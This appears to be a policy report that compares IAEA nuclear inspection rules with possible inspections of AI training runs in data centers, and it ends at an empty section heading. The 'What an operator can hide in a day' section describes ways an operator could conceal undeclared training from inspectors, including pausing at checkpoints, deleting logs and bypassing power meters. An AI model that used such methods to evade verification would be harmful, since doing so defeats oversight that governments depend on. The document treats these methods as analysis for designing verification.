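# The IAEA Additional Protocol as a Model for Inspecting AI Data Centers

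## Background: nuclear safeguards, AI training and the rule to be checked

The Additional Protocol is a voluntary agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A state that adopts it tells the agency more about its nuclear work and lets inspectors into more places. The agency's Board of Governors approved the model text in May 1997, six years after inspectors in Iraq uncovered a weapons program that routine inspections had missed. AI executives and researchers have since suggested a similar inspectorate to check what companies and governments compute in the large data centers where they train AI models.

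Making a nuclear weapon and training a leading AI model both require physical inputs that an inspector can look for without having to find the finished product. A weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which are hard to make. Training requires thousands of specialized chips, along with the buildings, power supply and cooling to run them. The comparison has limits, mainly because a trained model is information and anyone who holds it can copy it.

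### What safeguards check

Safeguards are the IAEA's system of declarations, measurements and inspections for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They are based on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, which obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. A state meets this obligation by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement is called comprehensive because it covers all of this material, whereas a narrower one might cover a single reactor or shipment. All comprehensive agreements follow INFCIRC/153, a template that the IAEA Board approved in 1971.

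The negotiators of that template saw obtaining nuclear material as the main hurdle to building a bomb, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written largely at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. So they built the system around accounting for that material. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them, and inspectors take measurements at agreed "strategic points" inside the facilities the state has declared. The aim is to detect in time if a significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, has gone missing, and to deter states from diverting it.

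The system worked well at this task. Rosenthal and colleagues found no significant diversion of material under an NPT safeguards agreement. The weakness lay in what the accounts left out. Safeguards specialists call a declaration correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it lists everything the state had to declare. Suppose a state reports 40 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors find those 40 kilograms, but another 10 are in a building the inspectors have never heard of. The declaration is correct but incomplete, and weighing the reported 40 kilograms cannot reveal the other 10.

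On paper, the IAEA had to verify both correctness and completeness. The opening paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 give it the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material. But the document's detailed procedures confined inspectors to declared places, and in practice the agency put almost all its effort into correctness.

### Iraq and the origin of the Additional Protocol

Iraq was already receiving inspectors under a comprehensive safeguards agreement before the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider rights there, and inspectors used them to find a large secret effort to enrich uranium and design a nuclear weapon. Part of it was at Al Tuwaitha, a research center they already knew. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory there, but its scientists had separated plutonium, converted uranium and tested enrichment equipment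 in other buildings on the site. Inspectors had never visited those buildings because routine inspections gave them access only to agreed points in the declared facilities.

Iraq had larger, undeclared plants elsewhere in the country, at places such as Al Tarmiya and Al Jesira. At least one government had suspected Al Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have acted on that suspicion, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a visit.

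Some of the concealment did not break the reporting rules. Iraq properly declared the uranium ore concentrate it had bought from Niger and Portugal, but it did not have to report the more than 100 tons it produced itself, because the material was not yet pure enough to fall under the full procedures. Workshops that made enrichment parts handled no nuclear material, so they fell outside the agreement. Foreign suppliers had no duty to tell the IAEA about the equipment they shipped. A state did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it, so several big Iraqi facilities were still unreported at an advanced stage of construction.

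The agency's one instrument for going further was the special inspection, which governments had come to see as an accusation. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign. The agency's samples pointed to several campaigns, and American satellite images showed two undeclared structures that looked like radioactive waste stores. When Director General Hans Blix formally requested a special inspection, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which could not compel compliance either, so the IAEA could not resolve the inconsistency it had found.

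Member states negotiated the Additional Protocol between July 1996 and April 1997, in a committee open to all of them, to address these gaps. It extends declarations to parts of the fuel cycle that the older agreements left out, makes visits beyond the declared strategic points a normal procedure, and allows inspectors to take environmental samples in more places. The text is also a compromise. States report exports of equipment specially designed for nuclear use, but the lists exclude dual-use goods (those with both nuclear and ordinary uses), and nobody verifies the exports systematically.

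The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT had no duty to accept any of these measures, but Rosenthal and colleagues recount that their willingness to accept some of them helped get the Protocol approved. The United States offered to accept all the measures, while China and Russia accepted only those that concerned their dealings with states without nuclear weapons.

### Training runs and how to count them

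An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Operators, the companies or state bodies that run data centers, install thousands of these chips and connect them with fast networks so that many can work on one job. A workload is a computing job running on a set of chips.

A training run is the workload that produces a model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. The chips pass training data through the model, compute how far its output is from the desired one, change each weight a little to reduce the error, and repeat. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy of that file has the model. Using the finished model to produce outputs, such as replies to a chatbot's users, is called inference. Inference can run on the same chips as training, so an inspector cannot tell by counting the chips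 in a building whether they are used for training or inference.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, an addition or a multiplication. There are two ways to estimate the total, and the first starts from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × fraction of that peak achieved × seconds of running time

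A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days if it ran at 40% of its peak. At the same efficiency, 100,000 chips would reach that total in ten days, and 1,000 chips would need nearly three years. A limit in FLOP therefore applies to slow runs on small clusters as well as to fast runs on big ones, though the slow runs give an inspector more time.

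The second estimate starts from the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token (a word or piece of a word) for language models that use all their weights on every token. For a model with 400 billion weights trained on 14.5 trillion tokens, this again gives about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If an operator declares that model but the hardware could have done twice as much work in the time, the other half needs an explanation. Comparing the computation a site could have done with the amount its declared workloads account for is called compute accounting, and it is the closest data-center equivalent to weighing plutonium in nuclear safeguards.

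*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, sets the threshold for inspection at thousands of high-end AI chips in use for several months, so that smaller projects stay free of oversight. It closely follows the nuclear distinction by giving inspectors two tasks, checking that declared uses of computing comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires accounting for all the use of known data centers and making sure that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Iraq's secret program had both kinds of gap. An undeclared training run in a known data center would be like the unvisited buildings at Al Tuwaitha, and a secret data center would be like the secret site at Al Tarmiya.

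Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that states could circumvent the technical methods until much more research is done. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections could start sooner, but their results would be less certain.

### The reference rule

The rule determines what an inspector has to establish. The rest of this report uses the rule from *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an August article in the defense journal War on the Rocks. The parties must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips covered by the agreement. A run above that threshold without declaration and monitoring is a breach.

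Daley presents this as a hypothetical, deliberately demanding agreement between the United States and China. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request managed access if something looked wrong. Managed access, a term from nuclear inspection, means a visit with agreed limits on what the inspectors see. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

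The rule does not limit how capable a model may become. It warns each side when the other is starting a large training run, so that neither has to prepare for surprises. Daley thinks this could appeal to both governments if neither expects a short lead to become a lasting one. If a lead in AI could become decisive, the country behind would still welcome the warning, but the country ahead would be giving up part of its advantage and would have little reason to join. Daley assumes that neither government expects a short lead to last, and does not try to prove it. For simplicity, he also leaves out the other countries that host chips and cloud services, although a real agreement would need their cooperation.

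The rule also differs from nuclear safeguards in whom it covers. Comprehensive safeguards apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons, while this rule would apply first to the two leading AI powers. That makes it closer to Cold War arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, which is where Daley's own precedent comes from. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government chose its number by how much doubt it could accept rather than taking it from seismologists. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

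Governments would face the same kind of decision with AI. A measurement may show that a site probably ran no undeclared training above the threshold, with some rate of error. The governments would have to decide whether that rate is low enough. They would also have to set the threshold, which Daley's formulation leaves open. Baker and colleagues caution that, whatever threshold the parties pick, proof that a model took fewer operations to train does not show that the model is safe.

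### Who has proposed inspections, and where governments stand

The best-known call for an AI inspectorate came from OpenAI, one of the companies it would inspect. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build AI far beyond human ability. For projects above a threshold of capability or computing resources, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold would not need licenses or audits. They thought tracking computing and energy use could make this workable. Companies could start voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

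On September 23, 2026, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, briefed the UN Security Council. Altman asked for international standards, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei wanted common standards for testing and a way to verify what models can do, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). These reported requests are more modest than the 2023 proposal, because a government could grant all of them without letting a foreign inspector into a data center.

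The governments in the room disagreed even about that. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community must regulate AI as it had the atom. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed any new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology blocs and argued that every country should be free to choose its own AI. Two days earlier, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared that AI must stay under human control, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a release from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

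President Trump told the General Assembly on September 22 that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI and that it was far ahead of China and would stay there. Daley worries about this position, in which a leader sees no gain in sharing warning. Yet within days the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to both governments' statements, recounted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work in practice. As of early December 2026, no agreement between governments appears to provide for inspecting data centers.

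Some of the preparatory work is happening outside Washington and Beijing. *AI needs trust*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues for using verifiers from countries without leading AI laboratories, because inspectors from a rival power might go easy on their own country's companies or use visits to spy. It proposes that Australia, which hosts 21 stations of the network that monitors for nuclear tests, let researchers test monitoring equipment in its working data centers. In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the methods that the United States and China might use to check each other. It found that some methods are more mature than others, and that arrangements both sides could accept still need research, testing and talks with the authorities and companies concerned.

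## Short-notice access: the nuclear rules and what they would catch in a data center

The Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit places at short notice that routine nuclear inspections do not reach. The IAEA calls this complementary access. Articles 4 to 6 of the Model Protocol, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints in full, set out when inspectors may ask for access, how much warning they must give, where they may go and what they may do there. These rules suit the nuclear industry, where evidence is hard to remove quickly because it is heavy, contaminated or fixed to the floor. A training run can stop within minutes, so inspectors using the same rules in a data center would catch different things.

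### When inspectors may ask for access

Article 4 allows access for three purposes. The first is to make sure that nothing undeclared is going on at a declared nuclear site, or at certain other declared locations such as uranium mines and stores of nuclear waste. Inspectors don't need any suspicion to do this, and they may choose any place on the site. The second is to resolve a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in it. This is the only ground for visiting research laboratories, component workshops and places the state never declared. The third is to confirm that a closed plant is out of use, with its essential equipment removed or disabled.

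The right to see any place on a site closes the gap that Iraq used at Al Tuwaitha. A data-center campus often has several halls, and an equivalent right would let inspectors visiting one hall enter the others. How much they could see would depend heavily on where the site boundary was drawn. Under the Protocol, the state draws the boundary itself, although it must include buildings that provide essential services to the nuclear facility.

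Article 4 also forbids the IAEA to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot work through the list of declared locations on a timetable. Under the preamble, the agency must keep the frequency of its visits to the minimum that effective safeguards require. Wider access has remained selective, as states wanted.

That restriction matters for computing because the obvious way to police training runs is to visit every large data center at random several times a year, and a fixed quota of visits to every site would be hard to reconcile with Article 4. The older template, INFCIRC/153, is a closer precedent. It lets the IAEA make some of its routine inspections unannounced, on the principle of random sampling, though the agency must still tell the state in advance, whenever practicable, the general periods in which it expects to inspect. An AI agreement would probably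 need both random routine visits to declared data centers and selective access to everything around them.

### Notice and conduct of a visit

The state normally receives at least 24 hours' notice of complementary access. If inspectors are going to a site anyway, for a routine inspection or to check the design of a plant, they can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. These periods are much shorter than those in the older template, INFCIRC/153, which requires a week's notice for most routine inspections and allows 24 hours only for sensitive places, such as sealed stores of plutonium or of uranium enriched above 5%.

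Inspectors have to give notice in writing, with the reasons for the visit and the activities they plan. They come during regular working hours unless the state agrees to other hours. State officials may accompany them but may not slow them down.

Two administrative rules keep the 24-hour notice period from turning into weeks. A state has three months to reject a newly appointed inspector, and if it does not respond, the IAEA can treat the person as accepted. The state must also issue visas within a month of a request, valid for at least a year and for several entries. Otherwise inspectors would have to apply for a visa before each visit, which would alert the state to the inspection. A 24-hour rule would need the same arrangements to work for American inspectors going to China or Chinese inspectors going to the United States.

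When the IAEA seeks access to resolve a question or an inconsistency, it must first give the state a chance to explain. It can ask for access before hearing the explanation only if it considers that waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, it cannot draw any conclusion until the state has had that chance.

The agency used this procedure in Iran. According to an IAEA report (2025), it asked Iran in 2019 about possible undeclared material and activities, and its inspectors visited three of the four undeclared locations concerned, one in 2019 and two not until 2020. The inspectors' samples still contained uranium particles, so the delay had not destroyed the evidence.

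Computer records would need protection during such a delay, since an operator who receives a written question about a missing month of activity can delete the relevant files the same afternoon. The right to explain first is worth keeping, because many odd readings will have innocent causes, such as a failed meter or a cancelled job. But an AI agreement would also have to require the operator to preserve all records from the moment the question arrives, and would need a way to check whether the operator had complied.

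Under another INFCIRC/153 rule that carries over to complementary access, inspectors may not operate a facility or direct its staff, and must ask the operator to carry out any operation they want done. In a nuclear plant, this rule is mainly for safety. In a data center, it would prevent inspectors from logging in and querying the machines themselves. They would watch an employee type the query and see whatever the operator's software displayed.

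### Where inspectors may go and what they may do there

The state has weaker obligations and inspectors have fewer powers as inspections move away from declared nuclear sites. The table shows the combined effect of Articles 5 and 6.

| Location | What inspectors may do | If the state is unable to give access |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared site, or a decommissioned facility | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals | The Protocol provides no substitute |
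| Other declared locations in the fuel cycle, such as mines, stocks of impure uranium and some waste | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, use radiation detectors, examine records of the material | The Protocol provides no substitute |
| Declared research laboratories, component workshops and similar places | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, examine production and shipping records | The state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
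| Any other location the IAEA names | At first, only take environmental samples | The state must make every reasonable effort at adjacent locations or by other means |

The last row covers places the state never declared. Inspectors can name any location in the country, but at an undeclared one they may at first only collect environmental samples, such as soil, water or dust wiped from a surface. They may look around and use radiation detectors there only if the sample results leave the question open. These limits are easy to overlook because press reports often describe the Protocol as a right to inspect undeclared sites. The negotiators gave inspectors narrow access to private and military premises and relied mainly on laboratory analysis.

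That order would make little sense in a suspected data center. Dust from a server hall does not reveal what its chips have computed, so the one activity permitted to the inspectors would not help them answer their question. An AI agreement would need a different first step for undeclared places. Inspectors would learn more by counting the racks or measuring the building's electricity supply than by taking a few cotton wipes, but a government with secrets in the building would find those steps harder to accept for the same reason.

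The list carries over better to declared places. Inspectors could look around to check whether the chips, cables and cooling equipment match the declaration. Seals can show whether someone has opened a cabinet or moved a server. Electricity meters could replace radiation detectors, and job records could replace shipping records. Article 6 also allows "other objective measures" if they are technically proven and the IAEA Board has agreed to their use. A similar clause would let an AI inspectorate adopt new methods without reopening the treaty, which would be useful because AI hardware changes every year or two.

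### How often the IAEA uses complementary access

Complementary access makes up a small part of the agency's work. Inspectors carried out 3,011 field verifications in 2018, of which 183 were complementary accesses, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. That was about one complementary access for every seven of the 1,314 nuclear facilities and other locations where the agency was working. In 2017, 140 of the 2,843 field verifications were complementary accesses.

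The total number of verifications has changed little since then. The IAEA reported 3,136 field verifications for 2023, which took 14,302 days of inspectors' time. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 for 2025, across 191 states. If complementary access kept its 2018 share, it accounted for about 180 of the 2025 verifications.

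By June 30, 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). At the end of the year, the number in force was still 144, and another 12 states had signed a Protocol but not brought it into force. China has had one in force since 2002 and the United States since 2009. If the IAEA spread 183 visits evenly over 144 states, each would receive between one and two a year.

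For each state, IAEA analysts list the routes by which it could acquire material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near term if the state could complete it within two years, medium term if it would need two to five years, and long term beyond that. The agency checks more often for short routes and for routes that involve sensitive material such as separated plutonium. Complementary access is one of the main ways it looks for undeclared steps on a route, alongside work at headquarters such as studying satellite images and trade data.

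An AI inspectorate could plan its visits the same way, but its timescales would be far shorter. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips finish a training run in ten days, a small part of the IAEA's shortest category. The IAEA's reporting schedule would also be too slow. The agency has 60 days to tell a state what its inspectors did on a visit, and it draws its formal conclusions once a year. If a rule is meant to give early warning of large training runs, an annual conclusion could arrive after the model was already in use.

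### Iran and Saudi Arabia without the Protocol

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but has never brought it into force. It began applying the Protocol in 2016 under its 2015 nuclear deal with major powers, but stopped in 2021 as the deal collapsed after the United States withdrew in 2018. Since 2021, the IAEA has had no right to make short-notice visits outside the places where the older agreement lets inspectors go.

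Inspectors later lost much more access, for reasons that had little to do with the Protocol. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on June 13. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities that day, and the visit never took place. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, what state it was in or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the facilities that Israel and the United States bombed.

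Iran had declared the Isfahan plant, so its comprehensive safeguards agreement already required it to admit inspectors there. The missing Protocol therefore does not explain the Isfahan gap, and a government that closes its declared plants to inspectors would be unlikely to open its undeclared ones. Iran's decision in 2021 to stop applying the Protocol took away the agency's ability to follow up suspicions elsewhere in the country, like those that led to the three visits in 2019 and 2020.

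The case also shows that inspectors can lose track of material when inspections are interrupted. In June 2026, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the material at the bombed sites (IAEA, 2026). This is an unbroken record of the material's location and quantity, which seals, cameras and inspections maintain between measurements. The missing record covers 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors have been unable to verify since June 2025.

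If inspectors ever return, they can at least search for that uranium and weigh it. Inspectors could likewise recount chips that had been out of view for a year. But even if every chip was still there, they would have no direct measure of what the chips had computed during that year unless some instrument had recorded it at the time.

Saudi Arabia has agreed to short-notice visits without accepting the Protocol. In July 2026, it reached a civil nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that would let it enrich uranium. Grossi said in September that the IAEA would have powers "very, very similar" to those in an Additional Protocol for sensitive activities such as enrichment (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*).

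The text that went to the IAEA Board in November is narrower than this suggests. Inspectors already on a covered site can see any other place on it with two hours' notice, and otherwise they must give 24 hours, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Both periods match the Protocol, but the right applies only on covered sites, meaning those Saudi Arabia has declared. The kingdom promises not to enrich or reprocess anywhere else, but inspectors have no short-notice right to check. If they suspected a secret plant, they would have to request a special inspection, the tool that failed in North Korea.

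Grossi called the result "very satisfactory" for this agreement but acknowledged that the Protocol provides more access. His praise deserves some caution, because he is a candidate for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him. As of mid-November, the US Congress had not approved the wider deal.

A first agreement on data centers could easily take the Saudi form. Each government would list its large data centers, promise not to do large training runs elsewhere, and admit inspectors to the listed sites at short notice. This would be a gain, because inspectors could enter every hall of a listed site, but it would give them no access to a secret data center.

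### What an operator can hide in a day

Suppose an operator is running a training job that it should have declared, and a notice of inspection arrives. The operator can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other information needed to continue the run, then stop the job and resume it after the inspectors leave. Training software already saves checkpoints regularly, because chips and cables sometimes fail during long runs and the job has to restart.

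The operator can also remove the files it saved by copying them to another site, then deleting the originals and the logs that mention them. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, occupies 800 gigabytes, which takes a little over a minute to copy over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. A full checkpoint is several times larger but would still take only minutes.

The operator can switch the chips to inference for paying customers or to a declared training run before the inspectors arrive, rather than leave them idle. Inspectors would find a busy data center that really was doing lawful work during the visit.

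Hardware would be harder to hide. If each server holds eight chips, a cluster of 10,000 chips has 1,250 servers. To empty the building in 24 hours, workers would have to disconnect a server from its power, network and often its coolant every 69 seconds. With two hours' notice, they would have less than six seconds per server. They would also need trucks and somewhere to put the servers, and they would leave behind transformers and cooling equipment sized for the servers they had removed.

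Inspectors who visit with 24 hours' notice can establish fairly well how many chips a site contains, how they are connected and how much power they can draw. These facts set an upper limit on what the site could compute. Inspectors can learn much less about what the site computed last month, or even the day before.

Shortening the notice from 24 hours to two would make hiding a workload only slightly harder, because saving a checkpoint and switching jobs takes minutes. Even inspectors who arrive unannounced have to show their papers at the gate, wait for an escort and walk to the server hall. An operator who prepared for such visits would have written a script to make the switch.

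The rule on working hours would help an evader even more. Nuclear inspectors lose little by coming only in the daytime, since a centrifuge plant looks the same at any hour. But a 40-hour working week leaves 128 of 168 hours free of inspectors. An operator could confine its undeclared training to nights and weekends, and a run that needed 90 days of continuous training would then take 118 days. Inspectors could visit every working day without notice and never arrive while it was running. An AI agreement would therefore have to allow visits at any hour.

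### The chance of arriving during a run

Even if operators never paused anything, inspectors would have to be lucky with their dates. Assume that a run lasts *d* days within a given year, and that *n* visits fall on days chosen independently and at random. The chance that at least one visit falls during the run is

P = 1 − (1 − d/365)^n

A run of 90 days fills about a quarter of the year, so one random visit misses it with probability 0.753. Four visits all miss it with probability 0.753^4, or 0.32, which leaves a 0.68 chance that at least one of them finds the run in progress. With 12 visits the chance rises to 0.97. Shorter runs are much harder to meet:

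| Length of the run | Chance with 4 visits a year | Chance with 12 visits a year | Visits a year for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.68 | 0.97 | 11 |
| 30 days | 0.29 | 0.64 | 35 |
| 10 days | 0.11 | 0.28 | 108 |

The 100,000 chips in the earlier example could complete the ten-day run, so the biggest clusters would need visits about twice a week. At the 2018 nuclear rate of one complementary access for every seven locations, a visit would coincide with a 90-day run only about 3% of the time. Field verifications of all kinds averaged a little over two per location, which would raise the chance to about one in two.

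All these figures are the chance that inspectors are in the building during the run. To catch it, they must also arrive before the operator pauses it, and then recognize it. Suppose the operator fails to pause the run in time on one visit in ten, and inspectors who see it running can tell it from lawful work half the time. Each visit during the run then has a 5% chance of exposing it. With twelve visits a year, the chance of catching the 90-day run falls from 0.97 to 0.14. If the operator always pauses in time, the chance is zero however often inspectors come.

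An operator who feared exposure would readily pause a run for each visit, because the delay is small. A 24-hour pause takes up about 1% of a 90-day run. With four visits a year, the operator can expect to pause once during the run. With 12 visits, it can expect three pauses, for a total loss of about 3%. Inspectors would have to come about 37 times a year before the pauses slowed the run by a tenth.

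Resident inspectors would avoid the problem of timing, but they still could not tell by looking whether the machines were running training or inference. Their presence would help only if they had something to measure, and an instrument that could measure it for them could also do so when no inspector was there.

### What must be recording before the visit

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a related problem at plants that process material continuously, where they can learn little about the rest of the month from a one-day visit. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, looked at centrifuge enrichment plants, where an operator might produce more low-enriched uranium than it declares. They judged that the IAEA's existing approach needed strengthening to detect this with adequate probability. The mailbox is a secure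 system through which the operator reports its plant's status to the IAEA every day. Some fuel-fabrication plants had by then been using such declarations for two decades.

The mailbox makes a false entry risky because the operator must submit it before knowing whether inspectors will come to check. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a trial of the idea at a uranium fuel plant. The operator declares what each item contains, then must keep the newly declared items available for an agreed time. Inspectors who come during that time can measure a random sample and draw a statistical conclusion about the rest.

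A data center operator could likewise compute a cryptographic fingerprint of its job logs each day and send it to the inspectorate. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the files, and any later change to the files would produce a different number. The logs could stay on site, and the inspectorate would learn nothing about the work from the fingerprint alone. During a visit, inspectors would choose some past dates at random, ask for the logs from those days and check that they matched the fingerprints sent earlier.

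Records let inspectors check many days in one visit, so they don't have to be present during the run. If they examine 12 random days from the past year, the chance that at least one belongs to a 90-day run is 97%, the same as for 12 separate visits. If they examine 30, it exceeds 99.9%. Pausing the job for the visit doesn't hide it, because the other 89 days remain in the record. To have a 95% chance of sampling a day from a ten-day run, inspectors would need to examine about a hundred days. That would be a heavy program of separate visits, but it is an ordinary amount of data for a computer to search.

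Inspectors may examine a day of the hidden run and still fail to recognize it. If they recognize it on only half of such days, and their errors are independent, checking 30 days gives a 0.98 probability of detecting it. But the errors may well not be independent, because an operator with a good disguise would use it every day, and a check that failed on one day would probably fail on all of them.

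The fingerprint also cannot reveal a log that was false from the start, because it proves only that nobody has altered the log since the fingerprint was made. Inspectors therefore need a second record that does not come from the operator's software. Power meters are the most promising source, since they would show both the hidden run and any sudden dip or change of pattern when the notice of inspection arrived. Seals or cameras on the racks would show whether chips had been added or removed between visits. For declared runs, inspectors could test saved checkpoints against the logs.

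These instruments have to be in place before any suspicion arises, and the records have to be kept for longer than the interval between visits. The IAEA's pre-NPT safeguards system of the 1960s required states to keep records for at least two years, which would cover eight quarterly visits to a data center. The instruments should also send their data off site as they record it, because the operator could tamper with data stored only on site. The Additional Protocol already requires states to let the agency's cameras and measuring devices transmit data automatically to its offices.

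The agency relies heavily on such equipment. It maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, and it monitored 165 facilities through remote data transmission in 2023. In Ukraine, remote systems have helped it track material at plants that the war made hard for inspectors to reach. The IAEA reports that its cameras, measuring systems and electronic seals were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. But that figure only reflects breakdowns, and an operator could bypass a working power meter by running an extra cable around it.

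Short notice does help inspectors find physical workarounds, such as an unmetered power line, a bypassed sensor or a second network hidden under the floor. Removing these without a trace takes longer than stopping a job, so inspectors who arrive with two hours' notice have a fair chance of finding them. Under the nuclear rules, however, inspectors can use the two-hour period only when they are visiting the site for another reason, such as a routine inspection. A data-center agreement would need to provide for such visits, and the simplest would be a regular visit, perhaps monthly, to read and service the meters.

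## Declared sites and chip inventories

Inspectors can recognize an extra power line or an unlisted row of servers only if they know what a data center should contain. Nuclear inspectors rely on two sets of documents for this kind of information: declarations under Article 2 of the Additional Protocol, which describe a state's sites, research, factories and plans, and inventory listings under the older safeguards agreements, which itemize the nuclear material in each facility. A data-center agreement would need an equivalent of both.

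### What a state declares under Article 2

A state must submit its first declaration within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force and update most of it by May 15 each year. For every nuclear site, it must provide a map and a general description of each building, including what the building is used for and, if that isn't obvious from its use, what it contains. Under this rule, Iraq would have had to describe the buildings at Al Tuwaitha where its scientists separated plutonium, or give a false description that inspectors could check by entering them.

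Article 2, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints, also covers work away from nuclear sites. The state reports government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if the research uses no nuclear material. It need only make "every reasonable effort" to report private research, and only on sensitive subjects such as enrichment and reprocessing. The state also reports the scale of operations at factories that make listed items, such as centrifuge rotor tubes.

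Every quarter, the state reports its exports of listed equipment, including the quantity, the date and where the buyer intends to use it. An importing state has 60 days to confirm a shipment if the IAEA asks. The state also submits its approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years. If the IAEA thinks a building outside a site serves the work on the site, it can ask who runs the building and what they do there.

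Each of these items has a plausible counterpart in computing:

| Nuclear declaration | Computing counterpart |
|---|---|
| Site map, with each building's use and contents | Campus map, with each hall's floor area, power supply and cooling |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Chips by model, serial number and rack, with the network that connects them |
| Research on the fuel cycle | Research on chip design and on splitting a training run between distant sites |
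| Factories that make listed equipment | Factories that make AI chips, their memory and their networking equipment |
| Exports of listed equipment | Shipments of chips, by serial number and buyer |
| Ten-year plans | Planned data centers, chip orders and power contracts |

The research row applies least well to AI. Enrichment research requires unusual equipment and occurs in few places, but a team can study training methods on ordinary rented chips. A duty to report this research would apply to many university departments, and inspectors would learn little from their reports.

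Expansion plans would be more useful, because the grid connection for a large data center takes years to arrange. The Additional Protocol's ten-year planning period is too long for chip orders, but inspectors could use a two-year forecast of power and floor space to decide where to look next.

A list of chips that omits the cables and switches linking them leaves out part of what the site can do, though this networking equipment has no obvious nuclear equivalent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists limits on the speed of these links as one way to allow inference while preventing training. Inspectors would need a declared network layout to check such a limit.

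Yearly updates would be too slow. An operator could install 100,000 chips in June, finish the ten-day run from the earlier example in July, and report the chips the following May. Operators would have to report chips when they arrive, preferably before switching them on.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches an agreement in which states would tell an international organization the location, capability and unique identifier of each advanced AI chip they have. They would report the same details for the machines that make chips. They would keep the chips in factories, data centers, storage sites or disposal sites, except for limited periods in transit. A large stock of chips in an undeclared warehouse would therefore be a breach, and inspectors would not have to prove what anyone had computed with it.

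### The inventory listing and Krawec's hardware report

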